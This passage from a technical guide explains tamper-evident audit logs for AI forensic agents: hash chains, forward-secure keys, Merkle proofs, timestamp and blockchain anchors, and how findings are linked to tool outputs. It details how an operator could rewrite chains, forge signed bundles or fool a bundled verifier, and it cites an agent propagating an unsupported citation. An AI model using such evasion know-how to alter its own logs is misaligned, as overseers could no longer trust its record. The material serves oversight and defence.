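The parser in c-002 produced about 6 megabytes of output. Each Prefetch file records its program's run times and lists the files the program loaded while starting, and these lists make up most of the output. The gateway left out the lists and sent the model one short row for each of the 180 programs.

If the log contained only the raw digest, a reviewer could confirm what the parser had produced but not what the agent had received. Suppose the gateway had cut off the output before the row for sync.exe. The raw output would still contain 14:02:11, so F-001 would appear well supported even though the model had never received that row and must have guessed the time or taken it from elsewhere.

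If the record held only the delivered digest, the reviewer could miss the opposite error. A faulty filter might drop the row for sync.exe, and the agent would correctly report that the program didn't appear in the text it received. The reviewer would find that the report matched the delivered output, and would discover the missing row only by looking at the raw output.

The log therefore needs both digests and the rule that turned one output into the other. In c-002 the rule is summary-v3, a fixed procedure that anyone can reapply to the raw output. If the new result has the digest e20b…, the gateway applied the rule as recorded. This check doesn't work if another language model wrote the summary, because it may write something different the next time, so the operator then has to keep the summary itself.

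The digest e20b… covers only the text that left the gateway. If the agent program shortens that text again before sending it to the model, the change will appear only in the transcript.

### Keeping the output itself

Nobody can recover 6 megabytes of parser output from a 32-byte SHA-256 digest. If the operator kept the digest but deleted the output, a reviewer could test whether a given file was the original output but couldn't look up the row for sync.exe. F-001 would rest on a record that proves only that some output existed.

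She could run the parser on the image again. This is a useful check but a poor substitute for storage, because the second output may differ from the first for harmless reasons:

- Many programs print the time at which they ran.
- A parser that works on several files at once may list them in whatever order they finish.
- The output may include the path of a temporary folder with a random name.

Any one of these alters the whole digest. VERDICT DFIR, another forensic agent, re-runs the cited tool, compares the output digests and blocks findings whose output has changed. With plain digests, this check could reject a sound finding because two rows had swapped.

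A normalised digest avoids these false alarms. Before hashing, the gateway removes details known to vary between runs and puts the rows in a fixed order. For c-002, it would drop the time the parser ran and sort the rows by Prefetch file name. If a second run gives a different raw digest but the same normalised digest, the decoded content is the same.

The procedure has to be specific to each tool, and the record should name its version. A rule that removes every timestamp, for instance, could delete evidence such as the last run time of sync.exe. Sorting rows is wrong for a tool whose row order carries information. The record should always keep the raw digest, since only it identifies the original output exactly.

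Full outputs take up little space compared with the evidence. Mulder made 1,508 tool calls in a case with 120 gigabytes of data. If every call had produced as much output as c-002, the total would have been about 9 gigabytes before compression. The outputs do need a separate store, because Sharif caps a record at 256 kilobytes and the output of c-002 is more than twenty times that size. Using each output's digest as its file name is convenient, because the record then leads directly to the file and calls with identical outputs share one copy.

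### How much of the output the model read

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces such as a word or part of one. Providers charge by the token and report the token count for each model request. They don't report a count for each tool call, so the log has to contain an estimate.

Suppose the request that led to c-002 contained 4,200 input tokens, and the model wrote 150 tokens to ask for the parser. The agent program then sent the whole conversation back to the model with the tool's result added, and this second request contained 12,600 input tokens. The result accounts for the part that is new:

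12,600 − 4,200 − 150 = 8,250 tokens

The estimate includes a few tokens of formatting around the result. Other things can distort it much more:

- If the agent requests the Prefetch and ShimCache parsers together, both results arrive in the same model request. The 8,250 tokens are then a joint total, which the operator can only divide roughly, for instance by the length of each result.
- Some models write hidden reasoning that counts as output but doesn't return in the next request. If the model had written 1,000 such tokens, the reported output would be 1,150 and the estimate would fall to 7,250.
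- Agent programs shorten long conversations. If the program removed 2,000 tokens of older text before the second request, the estimate would be 2,000 too low.
- Providers can store the repeated start of a conversation in a cache, and some report cached tokens separately. If the provider listed 8,400 new and 4,200 cached tokens, someone who used only the first number would get 4,050 for the tool result, about half the correct figure.

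The gateway can also count the tokens in the delivered output directly, if the provider offers a way to count them. This avoids all four problems but measures what the gateway sent, which may differ from what the model received. A large gap between the two figures suggests that the agent program shortened or dropped the result.

The token count is most useful when compared with the raw output. At about four bytes per token, the parser's 6 megabytes correspond to roughly 1.5 million tokens, of which the model received 8,250, or 0.55 percent. This doesn't weaken F-001, because the delivered rows included the run times of all 180 programs. But if the agent also reported that no program had loaded a certain malicious library, that finding would have no basis in c-002, since the gateway had removed every list of loaded files. A reviewer can't tell from the percentage which of the two findings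 to doubt, but such a low figure is a reason to check the delivery rule before accepting any claim that something was absent.

Totals for a whole investigation are harder to interpret. Mulder's 1,508 calls used 698,000 tokens, an average of about 463 per call. The models may have received very little of each output, which is plausible because Mulder puts tool results into a searchable database. The average also depends on what the total includes. A model processes the earlier conversation again with every request, so the result of c-002 would add 82,500 input tokens over the next ten requests if nothing removed it. A total that excludes cached tokens would omit most of this repetition. The log should therefore keep the provider's separate counts for each request as well as any sum.

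OpenTelemetry, the tracing standard, has common names for token counts. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* places them in the span for a model request, where a span is the record of one operation. The input count should include cached tokens, which also have their own fields. Separate fields identify the model requested and the model that answered, which helps an examiner because a general model name may point to a newer version a month later. The conversation text is optional, and developers may shorten it.

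OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes to them in each of the five releases from 1.37 to 1.41, including fields for MCP, cached tokens and reasoning tokens. The project has since moved them to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that as of 21 August the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release. An audit log can use their field names, but each record should give the version the names came from. Otherwise an examiner years later may not know whether "input tokens" included cached tokens.

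### Keeping sensitive inputs and outputs private

An examiner may have to show her log to people who aren't allowed to see everything on the disk. Replacing the inputs and outputs with digests seems to solve this. AdaptiveSentience recommends digests of results to detect tampering "without revealing sensitive data", and Sharif points out that nobody can reverse a digest to recover the original content.

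This protection is weak for short inputs, because an outsider can hash every likely input and look for a match. Suppose the agent searched the image for an IP address and the log contains the digest of that input. IPv4, the older and still common format, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 digests a second, so she could find the address within seconds. Canonical form makes this easier, since she knows exactly how the gateway wrote the input. Sharif's draft unintentionally includes an example. Its sample input digest begins with 9f86d081884c7d65, as does the SHA-256 digest of the word "test".

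When someone has to remove personal data, Sharif's design replaces the record with a placeholder that keeps the original record's digest and, if there was one, a digest of the full content. Anyone who can guess the content can therefore confirm it even after the deletion. Sharif seems aware of the general problem, since he tells operators to look for personal data in their records "even in hashed form".

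A salted digest prevents such guessing. The gateway generates a long random value, the salt, and hashes it together with the input:

digest = SHA-256(salt + input)

The plus sign means that the gateway joins the salt and the input. It puts the digest in the log and keeps the salt with the protected input. An outsider who guesses the right IP address can't confirm it without the salt. To disclose the input, the operator gives the reviewer both the input and the salt, and the reviewer recomputes the digest. The operator can't substitute a different input then, because she would need a second combination with the same digest, and nobody knows how to find one for SHA-256. If she destroys every copy of the salt, nobody can confirm a guess anymore.

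Each input and output needs its own salt. If the whole log used the same one, disclosing a single input would let the recipient test guesses for all the others. With separate salts, identical outputs have different digests, so a reviewer can't recognise repeated results from the log alone. The evidence file digest should stay unsalted, because the reviewer has to compare it with the one in the examiner's other papers, and nobody can guess the contents of a whole disk.

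The raw outputs also need to be encrypted and stored separately from the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this. Their log keeps each event's identifier, number, time, tool name and a digest of the full content, while the encrypted content is stored elsewhere. An outsider can verify that the log is unchanged without reading the content. She can still see the tool names, which can themselves be revealing if, for example, one belongs to a parser for private messages. The digest is computed from the unencrypted content, so without a salt she could also test guesses about the content against it.

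They also give every event its own encryption key. They derive a key for each batch of events from a master secret, then combine the batch key with each event's identifier to derive that event's key. The derivation is one-way, so someone with one event's key can't derive the batch key or the keys of other events. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events.

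This is selective disclosure, but the researchers acknowledge that if a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, the recipient can decrypt every event in the batch. Deletion is also awkward, because the operator can recalculate any event's key as long as the master secret exists, so destroying one key doesn't make that output unreadable. If she expects to erase single outputs, she should give each one an independent random key. She then has more keys to look after, and if she loses the key for c-002, no reviewer will be able to read the row behind F-001.

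## How hash chains, Merkle trees and outside anchors make changes detectable

The gateway's operator can edit its log in a text editor. If she replaces the parser's output for c-002 with her own file, she can also compute the new file's digest and enter it in the record, which will look as complete as before. To notice the change, a reviewer needs another value that depended on the original record.

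### A chain over the four calls

A hash chain supplies that value by mixing each record into a running digest:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

Here r_i is record number i in its canonical form, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the software joins the values on either side. The chain starts from an agreed value h_0, usually a string of zeros. With one record per call, to keep the example short, the invented case gives:

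```
h_1 = H(h_0 || c-001)
h_2 = H(h_1 || c-002)
h_3 = H(h_2 || c-003)
h_4 = H(h_3 || c-004)
```

The gateway stores each digest next to its record. The latest digest, h_4, is the head of the chain and depends on all four records and their order.

Suppose the operator replaces the output with one in which sync.exe last ran at 16:40:00 and updates c-002 to match. A reviewer who recomputes the chain from h_0 gets the stored h_1, but her h_2 differs from the stored one, so the check fails at c-002. If the operator overwrites h_2 with the new value, c-002 passes but c-003 fails, because the gateway computed the stored h_3 from the old h_2. Each repair moves the failure to the next record. Deleting c-002 or swapping it with c-003 breaks the chain in the same way.

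The check also depends on how the software joins the fields of a record. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a format for agent logs that at first separated the fields with colons. A field "a:b" followed by "c" gave the same string as "a" followed by "b:c", so two different records could share a digest. Stone switched to canonical JSON in April.

Changing the record format carelessly can also cause false alarms. The documentation of waxseal, a logging library for agents, describes a production system that added fields to its hashed records without marking the new version. Every older record then failed verification. In waxseal, each record includes a fingerprint of its format, and the verifier reports an unknown format as "unverifiable" rather than as tampering.

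### What a plain chain cannot detect

Because c-004 is the last record, the operator can change it and recompute h_4 without creating a mismatch in any later record. She can also delete c-004 and its digest, and the three remaining records still form a valid chain. This could matter a good deal in the invented case, because c-004 records the call that read the Windows event log, and that call's output is the most likely to undermine the claim that wipe.exe ran.

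The other, wider gap is that nothing in the formula is secret, so anyone with write access can change c-002 and then recompute h_2, h_3 and h_4 to get a valid chain over an altered log. A laptop can do this for thousands of records in under a second. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that keeps its hash-chained log on a different host from the agent, but concedes that a privileged user could rewrite the whole log. An outsider would find out only if someone had stored the head of the chain elsewhere.

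A plain chain is therefore useful against accidental damage and clumsy edits. Against the person who runs the gateway, it needs help.

### Secret keys and signatures

One remedy is to compute the digests with HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key as well as the data, so that someone without the key can't produce the right values. Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log* describes a log that uses HMAC for every link. The guide tells operators to keep the key off the disk that holds the log, but the key's default location is in the home directory of the account that runs the software, where an agent with a shell under that account could probably read it.

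HMAC has a drawback in disputes because a reviewer needs the key to verify the log, and anyone with the key can also forge it. Digital signatures avoid this by using a pair of keys. The gateway signs the head with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create new signatures. A signature on h_4 covers all four records.

With either method, outsiders have to trust whoever controls the secret key. This is good enough if the suspect is the agent or a thief who obtained the log file, but the operator can have the gateway sign a rewritten chain. In *NovaFabric*, which presents a system that seals agent runs with signatures, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges that a key's custodian can sign a false record that no later check would detect. Still, if the operator hands over one signed head in March and a conflicting one for the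 same four records in June, the reviewer can use the signatures to prove that both came from her key.

### Keys that change after every record

If a key stays the same for a long time, an intruder who steals it can rewrite old records. In Bernstein's design, changing the key ends one chain and starts another, so the guide suggests changing it about once a year. With a key change each January, someone who stole the key in December could rewrite the log back to January.

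Researchers found a way around this in the 1990s. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, give the full version of work that they first wrote up in 1998. In the same year Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, published a complete logging protocol. Leaving out its encryption, the protocol works like this:

1. Before the log starts, the logging machine shares a first key, A_1, with a trusted machine elsewhere.
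2. For record j, the logging machine extends the chain to h_j and computes a seal, HMAC(A_j, h_j).
3. It computes the next key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases A_j.

Suppose an intruder takes over the gateway just after it has sealed c-003. He finds only the key A_4. He can write a false c-004, but to alter c-002 he would need A_2, and there is no known way to reverse the hash function to get it from A_4. He can delete c-002 and c-003 but can't seal replacements for them. The trusted machine still has A_1, so it can derive every later key and will detect the damage.

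Under the protocol, the logging machine also writes a sealed closing record and erases the last key when the work is finished, so a log without that record is suspicious. Deleting the entire log doesn't help the intruder either, because the trusted machine has a record of the log's existence from the start. An examiner's opponents could use the same idea. If the operator has to register every run of the agent with an outsider before it begins, the examiner can't quietly drop a run through the gateway that went badly for her client.

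The scheme requires trust in whoever holds A_1, and the logging machine has to be honest while it writes. Kelsey himself gives this caveat in a message that Travis H. (2006) passes on in *Interesting bit of a quote*. The caveat is serious here because an operator who planned to cheat could keep a copy of A_1 and reseal everything later. Changing the keys therefore protects an honest operator's log from a later intruder much better than it protects other parties from the operator.

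Erasing a key can also be difficult. The developers of waxseal, which includes such seals, warn that a Python program can't reliably wipe its memory. They also had to guard against flaws like those found in 2023 in the sealed journal of systemd, the software that manages services on most Linux machines. Their verifier ties each seal to its position and can detect when someone has cut the end off both the log and the file of seals. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents *Nitro*, a logging system that instead encrypts its authentication tags, so an intruder can't shorten the log and reuse the tag that was valid at that point.

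*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) criticizes these schemes because a verifier has to derive all the keys in order. A forensic case with a few thousand calls needs only a few thousand extra hashes, though the work may burden a busy server. A more relevant problem is that anyone with the verifier's key can also forge seals. In *Logcrypt*, Holt and Seamons (2005) adapted the idea to public-key cryptography, which lets someone verify the log without being able to write to it.

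### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

To check c-002 against the head of a chain, a reviewer needs every record that follows it. Some of them may contain private material that she isn't allowed to see. A Merkle tree lets the operator prove that one record is in the log without showing the others. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest, the root, is left:

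```
d_1 = H(c-001)   d_2 = H(c-002)   d_3 = H(c-003)   d_4 = H(c-004)
a = H(d_1 || d_2)
b = H(d_3 || d_4)
root = H(a || b)
```

For c-002, the operator gives the reviewer the record, d_1 and b. The reviewer computes d_2 from the record, a from d_1 and d_2, and the root from a and b. If her result equals the root she already had, c-002 is in the log and unchanged.

This proof contains two digests, one for each level of the tree above the records. Each doubling of the log adds a level. Because 773 is between 2^9 = 512 and 2^10 = 1,024, a proof for a log of 773 calls needs 10 digests, or 320 bytes at 32 bytes each. To check c-002 with the chain instead, the reviewer would need h_1 and the 771 records after c-002.

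How a Merkle tree is built affects what its root proves. If a level has an odd number of digests, Bindschaedler and colleagues duplicate the last one. A tree over c-001, c-002 and c-003 then has the same root as a tree in which c-003 appears twice. The copy would be detectable because both records would have the same event number. Bernstein's log, which builds its tree over whole daily files, passes an unpaired digest up to the next level. It also puts one byte before the data at the bottom of the tree and a different byte before the pairs above, so nobody can pass off the digest of a pair as the digest of a file.

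A Merkle root has the same weakness as the head of a plain chain. The operator can alter c-002 and build a new tree, and all her proofs will match the new root. The reviewer can detect the change only if they obtained the old root before it was made.

### Anchors outside the operator's control

An anchor is a copy of the latest head or root, stored where the operator can't alter it. If an outsider received h_4 before the operator edited c-002, the rebuilt chain will end in a value that doesn't match the outsider's copy. The same mismatch will occur if the operator changes or removes the last record, c-004.

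| Where the digest goes | What an outsider can check later | Whom she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A second machine or write-once storage | The log against the stored copy | Whoever administers that machine or storage |
| A timestamp authority under the RFC 3161 standard | The authority's signature over the digest and the time | The authority, including its clock and its signing key |
| A transparency log | That a public, growing Merkle tree contains the digest | The log's operator, or people who monitor it |
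| A public blockchain | That a block contains the digest, and roughly since when | The network as a whole, to stay available and keep old blocks unchanged |

Of these, a second machine is the only one that normally holds the full log as well as the digest. The full log is useful because a digest can reveal that c-002 changed but can't restore the original. The Bernstein guide recommends sending entries to a separate monitoring system and comparing the two copies after a failed check to find the edited fields. Schneier and Kelsey thought that a machine with a fast and permanent connection to a trusted one should send every record there, and that their protocol was for machines without such a connection. They also point out that cryptography can't prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. A second copy gives an outsider little assurance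 if the operator's colleagues manage it.

The gateway sends only the digest h_4 to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of the digest and the time without seeing the log. If the operator edits c-002 in June, she can't obtain a March timestamp for the new head. But the authority signs any digest it receives, so she could keep two versions of the log from the beginning, have both timestamped and present the one that suits her.

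A transparency log makes that harder because its entries are public, so a reviewer could look up every head that the gateway's key ever submitted. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which lets anyone look for wrongly issued website certificates. The log's operator might show different trees to different visitors, so people who monitor the log need to compare the roots they receive. A blockchain has no single operator who could do this. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the first anchor for each batch of records as the valid one and a second, conflicting anchor from the same account as evidence of misconduct. The gateway's operator could still open another account, so the reviewer has to know in advance which account belongs to the gateway.

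An anchor proves only that a digest existed by a certain time, as Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*. It doesn't prove that a record was true or fresh when it entered the log. The operator could run the agent in the afternoon, edit the log all evening and anchor it at midnight. Frequent anchors leave less time for such edits. They also leave fewer entries unprotected at the end of the log, since nobody can detect the removal of entries written after the last checkpoint, as *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) notes of its own keyed chain. For a forensic case, it would make sense to anchor the log at intervals during the run and again when the agent stops, before anyone has read the findings.

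An anchor also cannot reveal a call that never reached the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 invented or omitted actions. A hash chain over the agent program's own log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that program exposed all 28.

### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much each layer contributes. They generated synthetic logs of up to 10,000 agent actions and recorded them in five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one. They then tried four attacks on the logs, which were editing events, deleting them, reordering them, and creating a fork, a second version of the log that starts the same way but continues differently.

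| Configuration | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected | Median time per event | Size per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured events in CBOR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With a hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle batches of 100 events | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
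| With blockchain anchors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

The 90 percent detection rate comes from attacks on ten positions in a 10,000-event log, including the last two events. The chain failed only at the last event. Had the researchers tried all 10,000 positions, it should have missed only one. The result confirms that a chain can miss a change to its last event, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks a chain would miss in practice.

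The Merkle batches closed this gap because the recorder had already saved the digests of the last hundred events. The last batch happened to be full, since 10,000 events fill exactly 100 batches. Events in an incomplete batch would not have been protected this way.

The simulated attacker was also rather weak. The researchers explain that an edited event no longer matched the digest in its successor or in the sealed batch, which implies that the attacker changed the event but not those digests. An operator with write access to everything would recompute them. Checks of the chain and the Merkle batches would then presumably find nothing, and only the anchors would reveal the edit. The paper's threat model does require at least one safeguard beyond the attacker's reach: intact anchors, uncompromised verifier keys and watchers, or a copy of the log on another machine. It also excludes anything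 that an attacker writes after taking over the host. The 100 percent result for Merkle batches therefore doesn't justify omitting an anchor.

Forks went undetected without anchors because both versions are valid when a reviewer examines them separately. With anchors, every forked batch had a root that differed from the published one.

According to the abstract, the full system "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but these totals include the 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes that plain logging already takes. The increase is 27.3 microseconds and 240 bytes. When the researchers replayed 38 real events from a coding agent, the increase was about 14 microseconds. Every hundredth event takes longer because it completes a batch, which raised the 99th percentile to about 4 milliseconds with Merkle trees and 30 milliseconds with signed anchors. This overhead is negligible for forensic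 work. In the invented case, the Prefetch parser alone ran for almost eight seconds.

The cost of the anchors depends on how often the operator publishes one, and on which network. The researchers ran 100 transactions on a test network and projected the fees for 100,000 events, at one event per second and with the cryptocurrency ether at $2,500:

| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
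|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

A layer-2 network collects transactions and settles them together on Ethereum, which makes each one much cheaper. At these prices, a log of 773 events would need eight anchors of up to 100 events each, costing about $55 on Ethereum itself or two cents on the layer-2 network. Actual fees vary, but on a layer-2 network they are unlikely to determine whether a log is anchored.

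### Whether a forensic log needs a blockchain

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for a blockchain when organisations dispute an agent's action without having agreed on an intermediary beforehand. Of the five mechanisms they compare, only the blockchain requires no such agreement. For an internal audit, they consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient. If two parties have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler.

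A forensic examiner can get a timestamp from an established authority without the opposing party's consent. This matters because examiners often start work before anyone knows who that party will be, so the two sides can't have agreed on anything beforehand. To dismiss the timestamp later, the opponent would have to argue that the authority colluded with the examiner or lost control of its key. An examiner who worries about this can get timestamps from two unrelated authorities.

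The blockchain doesn't entirely remove the need for agreement either. The researchers acknowledge that the verifier must learn from another source which contract and account belong to the recorder. She also needs the records, which aren't on the blockchain. The researchers didn't compare their system with signed digests or timestamps, so their evidence shows that blockchain anchors work, but not that they work better than those alternatives. Brömme, who also proposes a blockchain for agent records, accepts that timestamp services and transparency logs could fill the same role if users spell out whom they trust. Seyedkazemi Ardebili combines a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Merkle log, and uses no blockchain.

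For most forensic logs, a timestamp authority and a full copy on a machine outside the operator's control are probably the better choice. Write-once storage is enough for an investigation within one organisation, provided that neither the operator nor anyone under suspicion administers it. If the opponent is already known, the examiner can use an even simpler anchor and email the head of the chain to the opponent's lawyer every evening. The lawyer then has to trust only her own copy. A blockchain is worth considering when neither party accepts any authority that the other proposes, as may happen when they are in different countries.

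### A proof bundle with its own verifier

A reviewer also needs the log in a form she can check. Stone's AIVS draft, which he revised in September 2026, packs one agent session into a single compressed archive with five required files: the log, a description of the session, a signature, the public key and a Python script, verify.py. The recipient unpacks the archive and runs the script, without an internet connection or additional software. AIVS is an individual Internet-Draft, like Sharif's. According to W3C's *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group*, a community group at the web standards body, which Stone co-chairs, has adopted the draft only as a starting point for discussion.

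The format is convenient, but in its current form it would be a poor choice for forensic findings. Each row's digest covers seven fields, including the tool's name, the cost and the time, but not the inputs, the outputs or the error message. Stone left these out so that software can shorten outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. If c-002 were in this format, the operator could change 14:02:11 to any other time in the stored output, or change the record of which disk image the parser had read, and every digest would still match. This compromise was unnecessary, because software can remove secrets first and then hash what remains, as the waxseal library does, so that the chain still covers the stored text.

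The signature check also has a gap. The gateway signs one digest computed from all the row digests. The draft's verification procedure checks the rows against each other and the signature against the digest in the signature file, but it never compares that digest with the rows. Someone without the private key could therefore alter the rows, recompute their digests and leave the signature file unchanged, and both checks would pass. An implementation could easily add the missing comparison, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that it has.

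Even a flawless procedure would not justify running the supplied script, because the party under review provides both the evidence and the program that checks it. In Stone's example, a successful check ends with the line "VERIFIED: This session proof is intact and unmodified." A forger can replace verify.py with a script that only prints this line. The script might also attack the reviewer's computer. Stone offers a separately distributed verifier, but only as an alternative for companies that forbid running bundled scripts. Forensic reviewers should use it as a rule, or better still, use a verifier written by someone with no stake in the case. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed his evidence bundle to be checked with standard tools that the recipient already has. This approach is sounder, although no independent party has tried it yet.

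The public key in the bundle needs the same caution because, as Stone concedes, it is "self-asserted". A forger can generate a new key pair, sign an altered log and enclose the matching public key, and a correctly working verifier will then confirm the signature. The reviewer has to obtain the gateway's public key through another channel, ideally before the investigation starts. She should also check that the log is signed, because the draft makes signatures optional and its verifier reports success for an unsigned log with an intact chain.

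## How a finding is linked to the calls that support it

A reviewer who has verified the log knows that nobody has changed the record of c-002 since the last anchor. She still has to find the few characters in 6 megabytes of output that support F-001, and the citation "c-002" doesn't give their location. SANS asked for more precision in Find Evil!, its 2026 hackathon for forensic agents, where entrants had to trace every finding to a specific artefact, file, offset or log entry.

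### A finding record for F-001

An agent can submit a finding by calling a typed function, and the software behind the function stores the finding as a record of its own. For F-001 the record might look like this, again with invented values:

| Field | Value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding identifier | F-001, revision 1 | The software |
| Claim | "sync.exe ran at 14:02:11 UTC on 3 March 2026" | The model |
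| Status | Observed | The model, subject to checks |
| Call identifier | c-002 | The model |
| Raw output digest | 51d0… | The software, from the log |
| Locator for the name | Row SYNC.EXE-8C41D2F7.pf, field "executable" | The model |
| Quoted value | SYNC.EXE | The model |
| Locator for the time | Same row, field "last_run" | The model |
| Quoted value | 2026-03-03 14:02:11 | The model |
| Other findings it rests on | None | The model |
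| Review state | Draft | The examiner |

A locator identifies the exact place in an output where a value appears. This one uses the name of the Prefetch file instead of a row number because row order can change between runs. The software should look for the row in both the raw and the delivered output.

The quoted value is the exact text at the locator. The parser wrote the date in digits and the model wrote it in words, so a program can't find the claim by searching the output for it. The program can instead compare the quotation with the output character by character, and a person can then quickly compare the quotation with the claim. AgentDFIR uses a similar scheme for its own findings. One sample finding cites line 1 of a named transcript file and includes the start of that file's digest.

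A citation also needs a binding, the stored link between an identifier and the record it refers to. Bindings are easy to lose. For example, if the report uses short identifiers in place of the gateway's long ones, and the operator exports the log without the table that matches them, a reviewer who looks up c-002 from the report won't find it in the log.

Finding identifiers can collide when several people work on a case. AppliedIR avoids this in Valhuntir by including the examiner's name, as in F-alice-001.

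### Observed and inferred findings

A finding is observed if it only restates what is at the locator, and inferred if it requires a further step. F-001 is borderline. Strictly, the agent observed only that a Prefetch file gives 14:02:11 as the last run time of sync.exe, but most examiners would accept the short step to "sync.exe ran" without comment. F-002 takes a much longer step, from a ShimCache entry to an execution, so it can only be an inference.

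The model shouldn't make the final decision on a finding's label, because an agent that overstates a claim will probably give it too strong a label too. VERDICT DFIR's labels have three levels: confirmed, inferred and hypothesis. The model's instructions explain these levels, but software can lower a finding's level afterwards. It lowers any claim that a program ran unless at least two classes of artefact support the claim. It also lowers a finding by one level if the cited tool gives a different output on a second run.

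Under the two-artefact rule, both F-001 and F-002 would drop a level. That seems right for F-002 but a bit harsh for F-001, since a Prefetch file is fairly direct evidence of execution. But the rule would lead the agent to check the event log for a record of sync.exe starting, as a careful examiner would anyway.

A person's approval of a finding belongs in a separate field from labels such as "inferred". In Valhuntir, every finding starts as a draft, and only a human with a password can approve it. An examiner may approve an inference she finds convincing. If the software then replaced "inferred" with "approved", readers of the report could no longer tell that the finding was an inference.

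The grounding score that Valhuntir gives each finding is also easy to misread. The score is strong if the agent consulted at least two reference sources, such as a collection of detection rules or a threat intelligence database, so F-002 could get a strong score even though its evidence doesn't support it. AppliedIR sensibly treats the score as advisory and doesn't use it to block findings.

### Findings that rest on several calls or on other findings

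Suppose the event log does contain an entry for sync.exe, and the agent adds c-004 to F-001. Either of the finding's two sources is now enough to support it, so if the reviewer discovers that the Prefetch parser is faulty, F-001 is still supported by c-004. Other findings need all their sources. For example, "sync.exe ran twelve minutes after the user logged in" depends on one call for the login and another for the program, and it is no longer supported if either is wrong. A plain list of call identifiers doesn't distinguish these situations, so the record should state whether the finding needs all the calls or any one of them. It should also list calls whose output counts against the finding.

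A finding can also rest on other findings. Suppose the agent adds F-003, "someone ran sync.exe and then wipe.exe", and cites F-001 and F-002. F-003 can't be stronger than F-002, and a reviewer who stops at the cited findings won't notice the problem with F-002. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of AI research systems in which several agents divide the work, includes a real example. One agent wrote down statistics with a citation that didn't support them, and a second agent copied the statistics and the citation into the final report. Because the second agent copied its source correctly, the error is visible only to someone who checks the first agent's work, according to the paper. A forensic reviewer likewise has to follow the links back to a tool's output.

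Links can also be traced from a call to the findings that depend on it. If someone finds a bug in the ShimCache parser, the examiner needs a list of every finding that depends on c-003. Here, F-002 depends on it directly and F-003 depends on it through F-002. Because the log is append-only, software has to compute this list from the finding records. The same computation finds calls that no finding cites, such as c-004 in the original example. Most will be dead ends, but some may have returned evidence that the agent ignored. Mulder checks for evidence that it indexed but never cited, during a phase in which the agent must argue against its own account of events.

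### Revising and withdrawing findings

After a second look at ShimCache, the agent or the examiner will want to correct F-002. The software should append revision 2 rather than let either of them edit the record. Revision 2 contains the claim "wipe.exe was present on the machine", the status observed, a reference to revision 1 and the reason for the change. To withdraw the finding, the software would append a record with a reason but no new claim. Revision 1 stays in the log in both cases, and the report shows only the current version. The software should mark F-003 for review at the same time, since F-003 depends on F-002.

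Opposing counsel has a legitimate interest in the earlier version of a revised finding. If an agent first reported that a program ran and later reported only that it was present, counsel may want to ask what changed. The revised finding should therefore also cite the tool call that prompted the change, if there was one. VERDICT DFIR's developers plan to record this when the agent reverses or downgrades a finding, but they haven't built it yet.

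When two examiners merge their cases in Valhuntir, the version of a finding with the later modification time replaces the other, unless a human had approved the finding. The earlier draft should survive in the audit log, because Valhuntir logs every MCP call with its arguments, but a reader of the findings file won't know to look for it.

witness, a program by vinayvobbili, has a stricter design. It derives each finding's identifier from the claim and its supporting values, so nobody can reword a claim and keep the identifier. It can also recheck all earlier findings when new evidence arrives, and it withdraws those that fail by adding a correction to the log.

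vinayvobbili's test on a compromised machine shows why a finding's history matters. His agent first concluded that there was no outside control server, then dropped that conclusion and reported www.venetodns.trade as one, which he presented as a success. When he later built witness, he went back to the saved outputs and found the name only in text carved from the memory image, with nothing to connect it to a program that had run. He still believes the server was real, but the finding had gone from "none" to "confirmed" to "unproven", and someone who saw only one of these versions would be misled about how firm it was.

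### Three gates of rising strength

A gate is a check that software runs on a finding before accepting it. Three gates are common in forensic agents or easy to add, and the second and third each stop some false findings that the previous gate lets through.

| Gate | What the software checks | A false finding that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The finding cites at least one call | One that cites c-005, which never ran |
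| Existence | This case's log contains the cited call | "sync.exe ran at 14:20:11", citing c-002 |
| Value | The quoted value stands at the locator in the stored output | "wipe.exe ran", citing its real row in c-003 |

VERDICT DFIR's format for finding records requires a call identifier, so the software rejects a finding without one before anyone reads it. This citation gate stops an agent from adding a claim with no source, but it would accept any text that looks like an identifier. The gate is useful mainly because the other two gates can't work without it.

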